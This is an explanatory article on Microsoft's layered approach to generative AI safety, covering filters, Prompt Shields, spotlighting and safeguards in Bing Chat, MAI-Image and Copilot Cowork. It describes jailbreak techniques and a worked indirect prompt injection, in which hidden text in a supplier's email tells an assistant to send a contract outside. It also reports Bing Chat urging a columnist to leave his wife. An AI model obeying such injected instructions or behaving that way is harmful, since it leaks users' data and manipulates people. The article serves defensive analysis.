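# Microsoft's layered approach to generative AI safety

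## What are the four layers, and where did they come from?

Microsoft's layered approach to generative AI safety is a scheme for deciding where to put safeguards in an application that uses a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next words in a sequence. The first of its four layers is the model itself, at the center. The second is a safety system around the model, separate software that checks the model's input and output and can block either. The third is the system message, meaning the developer's standing instructions to the model, together with the data the developer supplies with them. The fourth is the user experience, which includes the application's screens, warnings and controls. Microsoft has recommended this arrangement since 2023 to customers of Azure, its cloud platform, and says the approach came from lessons learned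 on its own products, including GitHub Copilot, Bing Chat and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### The problem the layers address

After an LLM has learned to predict text, its developers usually fine-tune it to refuse harmful requests and keep to its intended uses. Sarah Bird of Microsoft argued in *Deploy large language models responsibly with Azure AI* (2023) that most applications cannot rely on this safety training alone, because models make mistakes and users can attack them.

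One such attack is the jailbreak, a prompt that a user writes to make a model ignore its safety training or its instructions. The user might tell the model to play a character who has no rules, or put the request in a cipher. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) lists both techniques. In an indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft also calls a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA), someone else hides hostile instructions in a document, email or web page that the AI reads, so the user may be blameless. Harm can also occur without an attacker. A model can produce a fluent falsehood, and a reader may accept it without checking it enough. This is called overreliance.

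To see where the safeguards sit, suppose a company has a chatbot that answers employees' questions about its travel rules. When an employee types a question, classifiers examine it first. These are models that sort text or images into categories such as violent or not violent. A severity threshold (low, medium or high) sets how harmful the text must be before the filter flags it. The application then sends the model the question, the system message and some passages from the travel policy. Supplying retrieved passages and telling the model to base its answer on them is called grounding, and the usual technique for it is retrieval augmented generation (RAG). The classifiers also examine the model's answer before the employee sees it on a screen with a link to the policy and a reminder to check the answer. Microsoft now calls a set of filters and the actions they trigger a guardrail, where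 it used to say content filters.

Security engineers call the underlying principle defense in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one failure does not become a harm. It works only to the extent that the safeguards fail for different reasons, and the four layers are not equally independent. Bird described the safety system as an independent layer, which is fair, since a prompt that gets past the model may not get past a separate classifier. The system message is less independent because the same model reads it. Microsoft acknowledged in 2024 that a jailbreak can lead a model away from both its built-in safety instructions and its system message.

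### From the Standard to the July 2023 post

In 2019, before it introduced the layers, Microsoft produced the first version of its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules that its engineering teams follow. It revised the Standard in 2022 and formalized a set of generative AI requirements based on it in 2023, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Much of the Standard follows a common pattern in which teams identify possible harms, measure them, mitigate them, and plan how to operate the system. Microsoft describes this pattern for customers in its undated *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models*. The pattern puts tasks in order but doesn't specify where in an application a safeguard should go.

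In February 2023 Microsoft launched the new Bing, a search engine with a chat feature that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. *The new Bing* (2023), a Microsoft paper from that April, contains nearly all the material of the later scheme but no list of four layers. Its headings are identify, measure and mitigate. Under "mitigate" Microsoft described ten measures one after another, including a waiting list, compulsory sign-in, classifiers, grounding in search results, and notices that the user was dealing with an AI. Classifiers and the metaprompt, as Microsoft then called the system message, share a heading, while grounding has its own.

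By July, Microsoft had regrouped the same material, putting classifiers in the safety system layer and combining the metaprompt with grounding. This grouping suits a company that sells a platform, because Microsoft can run classifiers for every customer, but each customer has to decide what its own chatbot is for.

Some of the vocabulary was in use by Build, Microsoft's developer conference, in May 2023. *An AI Guide to Microsoft Build 2023* (NatalieM, 2023) listed Bird as a speaker in a keynote on 23 May and in a session that afternoon, "Building and Using AI Models Responsibly". *Announcing Azure AI Content Safety* (Juarez and Bird, undated), a video looking back at the keynote, has chapters titled "Safety System" and "Metaprompt". Bird may well have shown the whole list at Build, but the session and chapter titles are not enough to confirm it.

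The earliest dated text known to contain all four layers is Bird's post of 18 July 2023. Bird wrote that most production applications need a plan with "four layers of technical mitigations": the model, the safety system, metaprompt and grounding, and user experience. The date is slightly uncertain because Microsoft revised the post up to November 2023 and could have added the list later. The list cannot be much later, though, because in an October 2023 developer blog Microsoft (2023) was already telling programmers to deal with responsible AI in different layers of their application, including "Metaprompt & grounding" and "User experience".

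Bird made the argument in the July post while announcing that Azure customers could now use Llama 2, a model from Meta. Azure's catalog also carried models from OpenAI and the Hugging Face collection. This variety helps to explain the argument, because customers could not assume that every model had received the same safety training. A safety system that works the same way whoever built the model is an obvious answer, and Microsoft had just begun to sell one, called Azure AI Content Safety.

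### Who is responsible for what

Bird divided the four layers into two pairs. The model and the safety system are typically platform layers, with built-in safeguards that many applications share. The metaprompt and grounding layer and the user experience layer depend on the application's purpose, so their safeguards vary a great deal between applications.

An example from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI guidance illustrates the reason for the division. A tool that summarizes online articles and a tool that summarizes a doctor's notes may use the same model and filters, but an inaccuracy in the medical summary is far more dangerous. A platform filter for violent or hateful text won't catch a wrong dose. Only the medical tool's developer knows that doctors will read the output, so only that developer can write suitable instructions, choose the right records for grounding and require a doctor to review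 the summary before it goes on file.

Customers still have responsibilities at a platform layer. Meta trained Llama 2 and OpenAI trained GPT-4, so the model layer also involves a third company, and the customer still has to choose a model, read its documentation and try it out. Bird also told customers to test the filters themselves. When Microsoft builds its own application, it has the duties of both platform and developer.

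In a blog post written after its November 2023 Ignite conference, Microsoft matched the four layers to stages of development. Developers deal with the model and safety system layers while they are still comparing models. They work on the metaprompt and grounding layer as they adapt the chosen model to its task, and on the user experience layer as they move to production, when designers join in. The four layers cover the risks that come from a model's unpredictable output. They don't include access controls, encryption, network isolation or logging, which Microsoft treated as ordinary software security that any application needs.

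### Two versions of the list

Microsoft has published two versions of the four layers. In June 2024, its training module *Mitigate potential harms* also used the July 2023 list. The Azure OpenAI guidance lists the layers as model, safety system, application and positioning. Positioning means teaching the people who use the system, or are affected by it, what it can and cannot do.

| Safeguard | July 2023 list | Azure OpenAI guidance |
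|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model and studying its safety training | Model | Model |
| Platform filters on prompts and answers | Safety system | Safety system |
| Instructions to the model | Metaprompt and grounding | Application |
| Grounding in retrieved data | Metaprompt and grounding | No separate place; citing sources comes under application |
| Review steps, warnings and AI disclosure on screen | User experience | Application |
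| Explaining capabilities and limits in documentation and user guidelines | User experience | Positioning |

The two platform layers are the same in both versions. The guidance combines the developer's instructions and the interface into one layer, which makes room for another covering documentation and user guidelines. It also drops grounding from the layer names, which is odd because Bird had placed it "at the heart of every generative AI application".

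It is hard to tell which version is older. The guidance has no date, but Microsoft counted an overview of this kind among its 2023 publications, and Bird's post already uses the word "positioning", as one of several ways to educate users. The two versions probably have a common source inside the company. The difference between them matters when someone counts the layers as barriers. Bird called all four technical, which is true of a filter or a forced review step, but a page explaining the system's limits protects only the people who read it. The July 2023 list is more useful for following a safeguard through an application because it separates the text sent to the model from the screen shown to the user.

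### Mitigation as one stage of four

In both versions, all the layers belong to the mitigation stage of the cycle that Microsoft takes from its Standard. The Azure OpenAI guidance describes the other stages most fully.

A team begins by identifying harms. It considers the model, the intended use and the people affected, and it carries out red teaming, which means attacking or stress-testing a system to find its failures. It then ranks the harms by priority. To measure them, the team writes many inputs likely to produce each harm, runs them through the system and scores the outputs against written definitions. Microsoft advises measuring by hand first and automating later. Next, the team adds safeguards at the four layers and measures again, because a safeguard that looks sensible may do little. Microsoft warns that its suggested mitigations might not be enough for some scenarios. To operate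 the system, the team releases it gradually, plans how to handle incidents and roll back a bad version, and sets up ways to block abusers and collect feedback. Gradual release succeeds the waiting list in the Bing paper and is not part of the four layers.

Microsoft notes that these stages correspond closely to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. The identify stage corresponds to map, and the measure stage to measure. Mitigate and operate both fall under manage, where Microsoft grouped content filters with monitoring, incident response and phased release in 2024. Govern, which covers policies, roles and reviews, has no separate stage in the customer guidance, though the last stage includes reviews before launch.

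When Microsoft described its own products to the public in the 2024 report, it grouped the same safeguards into two layers instead of four and called the result defense in depth. The platform layer included model choice and classifiers, and the application layer included grounding, system messages and user-centered design.

### What has changed since 2025

Foundry is Microsoft's current platform for building AI applications and agents (systems that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps). In September 2025, Microsoft's overview of responsible AI for Foundry still recommended a mitigation plan with four layers, within stages named map, measure, mitigate and operate. By December 2025, Microsoft had removed the four layers from the page and replaced the earlier stages with three new ones. Developers now discover risks before and after deployment, protect against them, and govern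 agents through tracing, monitoring and compliance tools. Protection applies at two levels, the model's output and the agent's operation, and its targets include unsafe actions as well as undesirable text.

Microsoft attributed both sets of stages to the same Responsible AI Standard, which is puzzling. The 2026 transparency report describes the Standard in its new form and groups its requirements under map, measure and manage, so "discover, protect and govern" looks more like Foundry's vocabulary than the Standard's.

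As of April 2026, the Azure OpenAI guidance still recommended the four layers, in the version with application and positioning, and Microsoft had updated the term "content filters" to "Guardrails". Bird's post and the later one on development stages remain online with the 2023 list. A customer can therefore find three different arrangements on Microsoft's sites, depending on the product and the page.

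The Standard has changed more deeply. Microsoft reported in 2026 that more than 80 employees from over 30 teams had helped to rewrite it. One chapter now covers Microsoft as a developer of AI, and a new one covers it as a deployer of other companies' AI applications. The developer chapter distinguishes between models, platform services and applications. Each has core requirements, starting with a duty to "know" the technology and the uses that need closer assessment. Further requirements apply in particular scenarios, such as frontier models, agents or emotionally sensitive conversations.

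These three categories from 2026 resemble the 2023 layers, but each is a kind of product with a team responsible for it, rather than a place to put a safeguard. "Platform services" includes much more than a safety system, such as tools for training models, running agents and storing their memory. "Applications" covers the system message, grounding and user experience. Every version has separated the platform from the application, but agents can now be part of either and depend on a model in both cases, so Microsoft chose not to assign them to any one category.

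## How does each layer work?

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarize an email from a supplier. The visible text is about a delivery date, but the sender has also written an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to find the employee's latest contract and send it to an outside address. The employee can't see the instruction, but the model receives it with the rest of the email. This is an indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft (2025) counts among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities people report to it.

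### The model

The developer first chooses a model, and the most capable one isn't always the safest. According to Microsoft's training module, an application that only sorts short texts may work well with a simpler model, which is less likely to generate something harmful. An email assistant needs a more capable model. Microsoft also tells developers to read the model card, in which the model's maker describes its abilities, limits and safety testing (OpenAI calls its version a system card). Developers should then try several versions of the model, because the harms can differ between them.

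Safety fine-tuning works better against a request for help making a weapon than against the hidden instruction, because sending a contract is unobjectionable and the employee might well ask for it. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) give the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars, which can be harmless when the user types it and an attack when it arrives in a document. The difference is who wrote the words, and a model cannot reliably tell, because it receives the system message, the question and the email as one stream of tokens, the fragments of text that it processes. Hines and colleagues also describe accidental injections, in which a model acts on an instruction that an honest sender meant for a human reader.

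Some developers now train models to give the system message and the user priority over retrieved text, which helps only up to a point. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that Microsoft helped organize, in which 839 participants wrote emails meant to make a simulated assistant send a message without permission. When the organizers replayed the attacks on models the participants had not targeted, 58% worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 22.8% on GPT-5. They also had a model write 500 new attacks using techniques from the contest, and only 10 (2%) worked on the later GPT-5.2. Nobody refined these attacks after a failure, as a real attacker would, so 2% probably underestimates the risk.

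### The safety system

Microsoft's classifiers check both the prompt and the answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. Under Microsoft's definitions, a violent scene in a novel can rate as low, a request for instructions on attacking a person as medium, and terrorist propaganda as high. The developer's threshold then determines what the filter blocks.

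| Threshold | Low-severity content | Medium-severity content | High-severity content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Medium (default) | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| High | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

The low threshold is the strictest setting because it flags content at low severity and above, and Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes it that way. Microsoft's overview of guardrails and its page on severity levels also state correctly what the setting flags, but they reverse the labels, calling the low threshold "least restrictive" and the high one "most restrictive". The same mix-up may explain Microsoft's advice to start restrictive, with "higher severity thresholds", and adjust downward later. A developer who followed this literally would start with the loosest filter and then tighten it.

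The medium default applies to text, image and audio models. Microsoft trained and tested the text classifiers in eight languages, including English, Chinese and Spanish, and warns that quality may vary in others. Any customer can change the thresholds, but only customers with Microsoft's approval can turn the harm filters off or have them label content without blocking it. In *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*, Zarfati (2023) described another option for approved customers, in which the application shows the answer immediately and the filter's result arrives later. This avoids a delay that Microsoft now estimates at 50 to 100 milliseconds per check, but a reader may see harmful text before the filter reacts.

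None of these classifiers would stop the supplier's email, because a request for a contract isn't hateful, sexual or violent. Prompt Shields is a separate set of classifiers that checks for attempts to take control of the model. Microsoft introduced jailbreak detection in November 2023. In March 2024 it added detection of indirect attacks and renamed the feature Prompt Shields, as Zarfati explained in *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks* (2024). The jailbreak shield checks the user's message for signs such as role play, ciphers, made-up conversations and demands to ignore the rules. The document shield checks third-party text for commands, including commands to gather information or commit fraud.

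By default, the jailbreak shield is on and the document shield is off. The employee's own message is harmless, so the jailbreak shield has nothing to detect. To check the email, the developer has to turn on the document shield and put tags around the email in the prompt to mark it as a document.

Even then, the shield may miss the attack. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran two versions of Microsoft's classifier on about 25,000 contest submissions that had made the assistant call its email-sending tool. The older version caught 60% and the newer one 68%. The team had set the detection threshold high enough to avoid false alarms on its harmless test emails, and a lower threshold would presumably have caught more. But ordinary work emails often contain instructions, and a classifier given only the text may have trouble distinguishing a colleague's request from an attack.

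### The system message and grounding

For the email assistant, the system message might tell the model to write a short summary and not to follow any instructions in the email. The application then retrieves the email and pastes it into the prompt. If the employee asks about a subject instead, the application searches the mailbox and adds the most relevant messages. Grounding the model in real text makes it less likely to invent an answer, but it also brings the hidden instruction into the prompt.

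In ordinary software, a programmer can separate instructions from data so that the computer executes only the instructions. An LLM doesn't separate them, so a system message makes some answers more likely without making any impossible. Hines and colleagues found that adding a warning about instructions in documents to GPT-3.5 Turbo's system message had almost no effect.

Such defenses can also fail under repeated attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that spent up to 500 rounds trying to make a model disclose information. The strongest defenses that relied on the model failed after 247 to 277 rounds, while an output filter prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, the attacker was acting as a hostile user, and a filter that recognizes a misleading summary would be harder to write.

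### Spotlighting

Microsoft's researchers developed spotlighting to help a model tell untrusted text from instructions. The application alters the untrusted text before the model receives it, and the system message describes the change. Hines and colleagues described three forms. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the document. Datamarking puts markers throughout it, so that "send the contract" might become "send^the^contract". Encoding converts the whole document into a format such as base64, which looks like meaningless characters but which a capable model can decode.

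To test these methods, the team generated 1,000 documents containing variations on one simple attack, which told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. It gave the documents to three OpenAI models, text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, in tasks such as summarizing and answering questions. An attack counted as successful only if it took over the answer completely, so a normal summary that mentioned the keyword didn't count.

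Roughly 50 to 60% of the attacks succeeded when GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized documents without a defense. Delimiting cut that rate by about half, datamarking to 3.1%, and encoding to zero. In question answering, the rate was 8% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. Datamarking did not lower the model's performance on four standard language tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo made mistakes decoding base64, however, so the paper recommended encoding only for the most capable models, which at the time meant GPT-4.

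These results were good, but the attacks were weak because they all had the same aim and nobody adapted them to the defense. Hines and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who learned the delimiters could copy them, and they suggested using random markers that change with each request. They also wrote that they did not clearly understand why spotlighting helps.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, in tests on Google's Gemini, markers placed every eight characters worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the attack's trigger phrases, which made the model less likely to respond to them. If this is also true of other models, spotlighting does less than its inventors hoped to show a model which text to trust, and its success may depend on the language and wording of the attack.

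Spotlighting did worse in later tests with more varied attacks. In the most complex level of LLMail-Inject, 53% of the teams that attacked GPT-4o-mini with spotlighting eventually succeeded. They knew how the defense worked but not which markers it used. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) measured attacks that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it. Spotlighting reduced their success rate from 11.1% to 8.1% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 but made no real difference on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 (17.4% without it and 17.5% with it). The models and attacks differ from those of 2024, so these figures don't measure how much spotlighting itself has weakened, but a developer who turns it on today should not expect a drop from 50% to 2%.

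In Foundry, spotlighting encodes documents in base64. It is in preview and off by default. Microsoft warns that the encoding makes documents longer, which raises costs and can push a large file over the model's input limit. The model's responses also occasionally mention base64 when the user hasn't asked about it.

### The user experience

By this point the model may have written a summary, and perhaps a message with the contract attached. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI guidance lists measures an application can take before anyone relies on the output.

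| Measure | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|
| Asking users to review and edit a draft before they accept it | Errors that users would otherwise pass on |
| Warnings, such as highlighted numbers where tests found the model weak with numbers | Overreliance |
| Citations | Claims that readers can't trace to a source |
| Disclosure that an AI wrote the text | Mistaking the system for a person, or trusting it too much |
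| Limits on the length of inputs and outputs | Undesirable content and use for unintended purposes |
| Prepared responses to sensitive questions | Offensive answers, or answers that make the system sound human |

Review matters most for the supplier's email. In Outlook, Microsoft's Copilot assistant can draft a message, but the user has to approve the text and send it. An employee who notices that a contract is going to a strange address can stop it. This fails if the employee clicks without reading, and it isn't possible when an application sends email on its own. A citation would help less, because it would lead the employee back to the email, where the white text is still invisible.

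Microsoft distinguishes between probabilistic defenses, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which prevent a particular attack whatever the model does. System messages, spotlighting and Prompt Shields are all probabilistic. The deterministic defenses include limits on which files the assistant can open, and a block on images whose web addresses could carry data to an attacker. An assistant without permission to open the contract can't leak it, even if every classifier misses the hidden instruction. This protection comes from access control, which is part of ordinary software security and not one of the four layers.

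### Guardrails on agents

An agent can act between the question and the answer, so checking only those two misses what it does in between. Microsoft introduced guardrails for agents at its Ignite conference in 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). They can act at four points: the user's input, a tool call (what the agent proposes to send to another program), the tool's response, and the final output. If the email assistant is an agent, the hidden instruction arrives in a tool response, where the document shield can examine it. The attempt to send the contract is a tool call, and an optional control called task adherence looks for tool calls that don't fit the user's request.

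Microsoft's overview lists agent guardrails as a preview feature, along with the tool call and tool response points. *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, which Microsoft published in November 2026, groups guardrails with the company's testing and compliance tools under the name Foundry Safety. The overview says that spotlighting has no effect on agents, but Microsoft's guided setup page says that Foundry enables it for agents that call external tools. Until Microsoft corrects one of these pages, developers need to test whether spotlighting works on their agents.

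An agent without a guardrail uses its model's guardrail. If a developer assigns the agent one, it completely replaces the model's. In Microsoft's example, the model has a violence filter set to high for input and output. The agent's guardrail has a violence filter set to low for input and output, and none for tool calls or tool responses. The agent therefore checks the user's questions and its final answers at the low setting, and doesn't check its exchanges with tools for violence.

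Since low is the stricter setting, this agent blocks more violent content in questions and answers than the model's guardrail would have. If the two settings were reversed, the agent would allow low- and medium-severity violence even though the developer had set the model's filter to block both, because the agent's guardrail replaces the model's instead of adding to it. A developer can also name a different guardrail in a call to a model, which overrides the usual one for that call.

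### When do the layers add up?

Suppose, for illustration, that three barriers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they all miss the same attacks, 10% get through, the same as with one barrier.

Partial overlap is more realistic, and even a small amount can greatly weaken the protection. Suppose each of the three barriers misses 10% of attacks, and half of those misses, 5% of all attacks, come from a weakness they all share. Each barrier then also misses about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. Even if those other failures are independent, slightly more than 5% of all attacks get through, which is 50 times as many as if all failures were independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) concludes from similar reasoning that researchers should often prefer a safeguard that fails in different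 cases from the others, even if it fails more often.

The LLMail-Inject results allow a rough check of whether detectors fail independently. One detector was Microsoft's text classifier. Two others were versions of TaskTracker, one using Microsoft's Phi-3 model and the other Phi-4. TaskTracker compares a model's internal activity before and after it processes the email. The text classifier missed 39.6% of attacks, the Phi-3 version 23.9% and the Phi-4 version 11.9%. If the three had failed independently, 1.1% of attacks would have got past all of them, but 4.4% did.

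The two versions of TaskTracker had the most overlap in the attacks they missed. Together they missed 7.3% of attacks, compared with the 2.8% expected if their errors were independent. The text classifier and the Phi-3 version work in different ways, and their errors were much closer to independent. Together they missed 11.0%, compared with an expected 9.5%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that different models' errors tend to become more alike as the models become more capable. This is a reason for caution about using one LLM to check another, although an LLM judge was the best single detector in the contest's first phase, catching 99.4% of the attacks.

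With Microsoft's default settings, only the model's training and the system message guard against the hidden instruction in the supplier's email before the model responds, and both fail if the model follows that instruction.

Adding filters can also block more legitimate requests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three filters each wrongly block 2% of legitimate requests. If their mistakes are independent, together they block about 5.9% (1 − 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98). If they all block the same requests, the total stays at 2%. For a company with 10,000 legitimate requests a day, that is the difference between about 588 wrongly blocked requests and 200.

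## How has Microsoft used the layers in its own products?

When Microsoft builds an application, it faces the same choices as its customers, including how many harmless requests to let a filter block. It has published accounts of those choices for Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4; the MAI-Image models, which Microsoft trained; and Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and edits files.

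### Bing Chat

Microsoft began with the model layer. In late summer 2022, months before GPT-4's public release, it worked with OpenAI to attack the model without any other safeguards. The testers tried to get harmful answers from the model, find ways to misuse it and learn where it failed, according to Microsoft's April 2023 paper on the new Bing. Experts then attacked the whole Bing application in several rounds before its preview opened, and other testers looked for weaknesses without trying to break it.

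In the safety system layer, classifiers checked search queries, chat messages and the model's answers. When they flagged something, Bing could withhold the answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results.

The metaprompt and grounding formed the next layer. Each time a user wrote, Bing sent the model the new message, the recent conversation, the metaprompt and text from the top search results, and instructed it to base its answer on those results. Early tests suggested that answers still departed from their sources more often on some subjects, such as calculations, company earnings, share prices and the exact dates of events. In the user experience layer, Bing therefore linked to its sources and advised users to check them.

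None of this prevented the product's best-known failure. In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, described a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft's paper more mildly reports that very long chats could become repetitive, unhelpful or "inconsistent with new Bing's intended tone", and calls this conversational drift. Microsoft responded by limiting the number of turns (one question and one reply) in a chat.

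Bing's turn limit fits best in the user experience layer, where Microsoft's later guidance puts limits on the length of inputs and outputs. It also changed the model's input, because Bing included recent conversation in every prompt. A long chat therefore surrounded the metaprompt with more of the chatbot's own earlier text, which may be why its tone drifted. The limit was crude and also ended harmless long chats, but a turn limit works even when the model ignores its instructions and classifiers fail to detect a problem. Microsoft said it discovered the problem through the preview, after months of red teaming, which is a good argument for gradual release.

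To measure harmful output, Microsoft needed many more conversations than its staff could read. Its specialists wrote templates for conversations that might lead to different kinds of harm, and a conversational agent used them to chat with Bing, playing the part of a user. Microsoft then took expert linguists' guidelines for labeling such text, adapted them for GPT-4, and revised them until GPT-4's labels agreed substantially with human reviewers' labels. Microsoft used GPT-4's labels to score how well Bing avoided harmful content.

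This was an inventive way to test a chatbot in early 2023, and Microsoft repeated the measurements whenever it changed the product or a safeguard. But GPT-4 labeled conversations it had helped write, so it could have overlooked the same things in both steps. The check against human labels reduces that risk, but it's unclear by how much because Microsoft published neither the rate of agreement nor Bing's scores. The templates also covered only the harms that someone had thought of, so they might have missed a chatbot declaring its love.

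### MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2

MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2 generate pictures from written descriptions. Microsoft AI, the division that trains the company's own models, launched the first in fall 2025 and the second in March 2026. According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena* (2025), users of Bing Image Creator could choose MAI-Image-1 instead of OpenAI's DALL-E 3 or GPT-4o by November 2025.

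Because Microsoft trained these models, it could add a safeguard at the model layer that it didn't have with GPT-4. It filtered explicit violence and child sexual abuse imagery out of the training data to make the models less likely to learn to depict them. Microsoft then tested MAI-Image-1 in five steps, which it described in its 2026 transparency report.

| Test | Reported result | Response |
|---|---|---|
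| Bare model, no filters | A "limited set" of harmful or misaligned images, especially after jailbreaks | Turned on filters for prompts and images |
| Filters on | Strong performance, with some difficult cases left over | Looked for refinements |
| Internal set of hostile prompts, filters on | A small subset for closer review, generally mild or ambiguous | Added more detectors |
| Public benchmark, detectors added | More images blocked, and the rest highly ambiguous | None reported |
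| Child-safety review | Children could appear when a prompt only implied them | Made the threshold stricter |

The filters, detectors and threshold belong to the safety system. Microsoft's example for the last test is the prompt "people jumping on a trampoline", which doesn't mention children but could easily produce a picture of them. With the stricter threshold, the system blocked more pictures, including some harmless ones. Microsoft accepted these false positives because a failure in child safety would be so serious. That seems reasonable, though it's hard to judge without knowing how many harmless pictures the system now blocks.

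Microsoft also used the other layers. A "prompt enhancer" rewrites the user's request before the image model receives it, so it is closest to the system message layer. When Microsoft builds the models into a consumer application, system messages instruct them to be cautious in uncertain cases. AI judges examine the finished pictures as another part of the safety system. At the user experience layer, Bing Image Creator explains what each model can do, how to write a prompt and how to report a harmful picture.

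Microsoft's report calls this case "building safety in layers". The three layers are training data, model evaluation, and safeguards in the platform and application. The team used evaluation to decide which filters to add, but evaluation doesn't block anything by itself, so it isn't a barrier.

MAI-Image-2 started with the same filters. Reviewers checked more than 2,000 of its pictures by hand and found "only a very small number" that were potentially harmful, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Microsoft also reported that the safety system blocked all sexualized or exploitative content involving children, and rated the model's risk as low.

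The missing number would matter at scale. If the reviewers found two such pictures in 2,000, the rate was 0.1%, and if they found 20, it was 1%. A service that made a million pictures a day would produce 1,000 potentially harmful ones at the first rate and 10,000 at the second. The rate also depends on the prompts, and Microsoft didn't report how many of the prompts in this private benchmarking were attempts to get something harmful.

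A separate test by Microsoft's AI Red Team has the same gap. The team attacked MAI-Image-2 in eight categories of harm, reported the weaknesses to the developers, and retested the model after repairs. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026) reports that the number of findings "decreased significantly" and that most of the remaining ones took moderate to high effort to reproduce, but it does not give the size of the decrease, so customers cannot tell how much safer the model became. The card does give figures for image quality in seven categories, with margins of error. Human raters' preferences gave MAI-Image-2 an overall Elo score (a rating based on choices between pairs) of 1190, plus or minus 8, against 1093 for MAI-Image-1. On the usual Elo scale, that means raters would prefer the newer model's picture about 64% of the time.

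The cards for later models contain even less. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.5 Model Card* (2026), from June, describes the same two phases of red teaming, before and after mitigation, but gives no results. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026), from September, describes safety as "broadly consistent with the prior model version", but the prior version's card has no safety results to compare against.

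### Copilot Cowork

Cowork, an agent within Microsoft 365 Copilot, plans and carries out tasks with several steps, such as turning meeting notes into a report and emailing it to a client. These abilities triggered a Sensitive Use review, Microsoft's extra scrutiny for high-impact AI. The reviewers and the AI Red Team identified jailbreaks, indirect prompt injection, harmful content and inaccuracy as the main risks.

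Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork and the 2026 report describe safeguards at every layer except the model. The models come from Anthropic, and the card refers readers to the models' system cards for their known limitations.

| Layer | Safeguards in Cowork |
|---|---|
| Model | None listed in either document |
| Safety system | Classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and protected material in prompts and answers |
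| System message and grounding | Instructions to decline inappropriate requests; answers based on the organization's documents, emails and calendars |
| User experience | Approval before sensitive actions, visible steps, pause and cancel controls, labels on AI-assisted output |
| Outside the four layers | The user's existing permissions, administrators' controls, phased release |

Microsoft calls approval Cowork's primary safety mechanism. Before Cowork sends an email, posts a message, schedules a meeting or changes a file, it stops and asks the user. For an email, it shows a preview. During Cowork's preview release, Microsoft explained that the user could allow the action once, cancel it, or choose "Don't ask again", which allows similar actions for the rest of the conversation. According to the transparency report, Cowork also doesn't need to ask if the user already gave permission in the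 original instructions.

The exceptions make Cowork more convenient, and a person who has to approve 30 emails in a row may stop reading them anyway. But they also weaken approval where an attacker would benefit most. In the case of the supplier's email, an employee who has already chosen "Don't ask again" for emails gets no chance to notice the strange address, because they agreed to let Cowork send emails before knowing what the next one would say or who would receive it. Cowork can also run tasks on a schedule, when the user may not be watching. The card's assurance that "no irreversible action is taken without explicit human consent" is true only if consent given in advance counts.

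Permissions also limit the damage. Cowork can open only what the user's account can open, so an attacker who targets a junior employee can't use it to reach the finance director's files. The attacker can still reach the junior employee's own files, including the contract. Microsoft notes in its report that indirect prompt injection relies on an application having the same access as its user, so an organization that gives employees too much access also gives Cowork too much.

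Cowork also treats outside data with caution and warns the user when it suspects an injection, according to the report. The application card doesn't list this warning among the safeguards. Neither document explains whether the model or a separate classifier detects the injection. If it is the model, an injection that gets the model to follow its instructions might also stop it from warning the user.

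Microsoft released Cowork in late March 2026 to customers in Frontier, its early-access program, and made it generally available in June. The staged release limited the number of people exposed to any early faults and gave the team time to collect feedback. Microsoft named a fault that the Bing preview had revealed and the change it made in response, but it has given no comparable example for Cowork.

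Before release, the team rightly tested whether attackers could make Cowork send emails to the wrong people, act without approval or exceed its permissions. Microsoft summarized the results of its custom evaluations as "a higher degree of resistance" without saying higher than what. The application card lists nine kinds of safety evaluation, all run with the safeguards on, but gives no scores. It names Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 as Cowork's models, but Microsoft has since added OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. A result for one model may not hold for another, since the model is one of the layers.

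### What do Microsoft's figures measure?

According to the 2026 report, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release from July 2025 to June 2026, or about ten every working day. Employees answer a short set of factual questions about a product, and software uses the answers to assign the relevant requirements, so the reviews presumably vary a lot in depth. Over the same period, Microsoft handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases. Its AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, and 18 outside firms and government institutes helped assess its technology.

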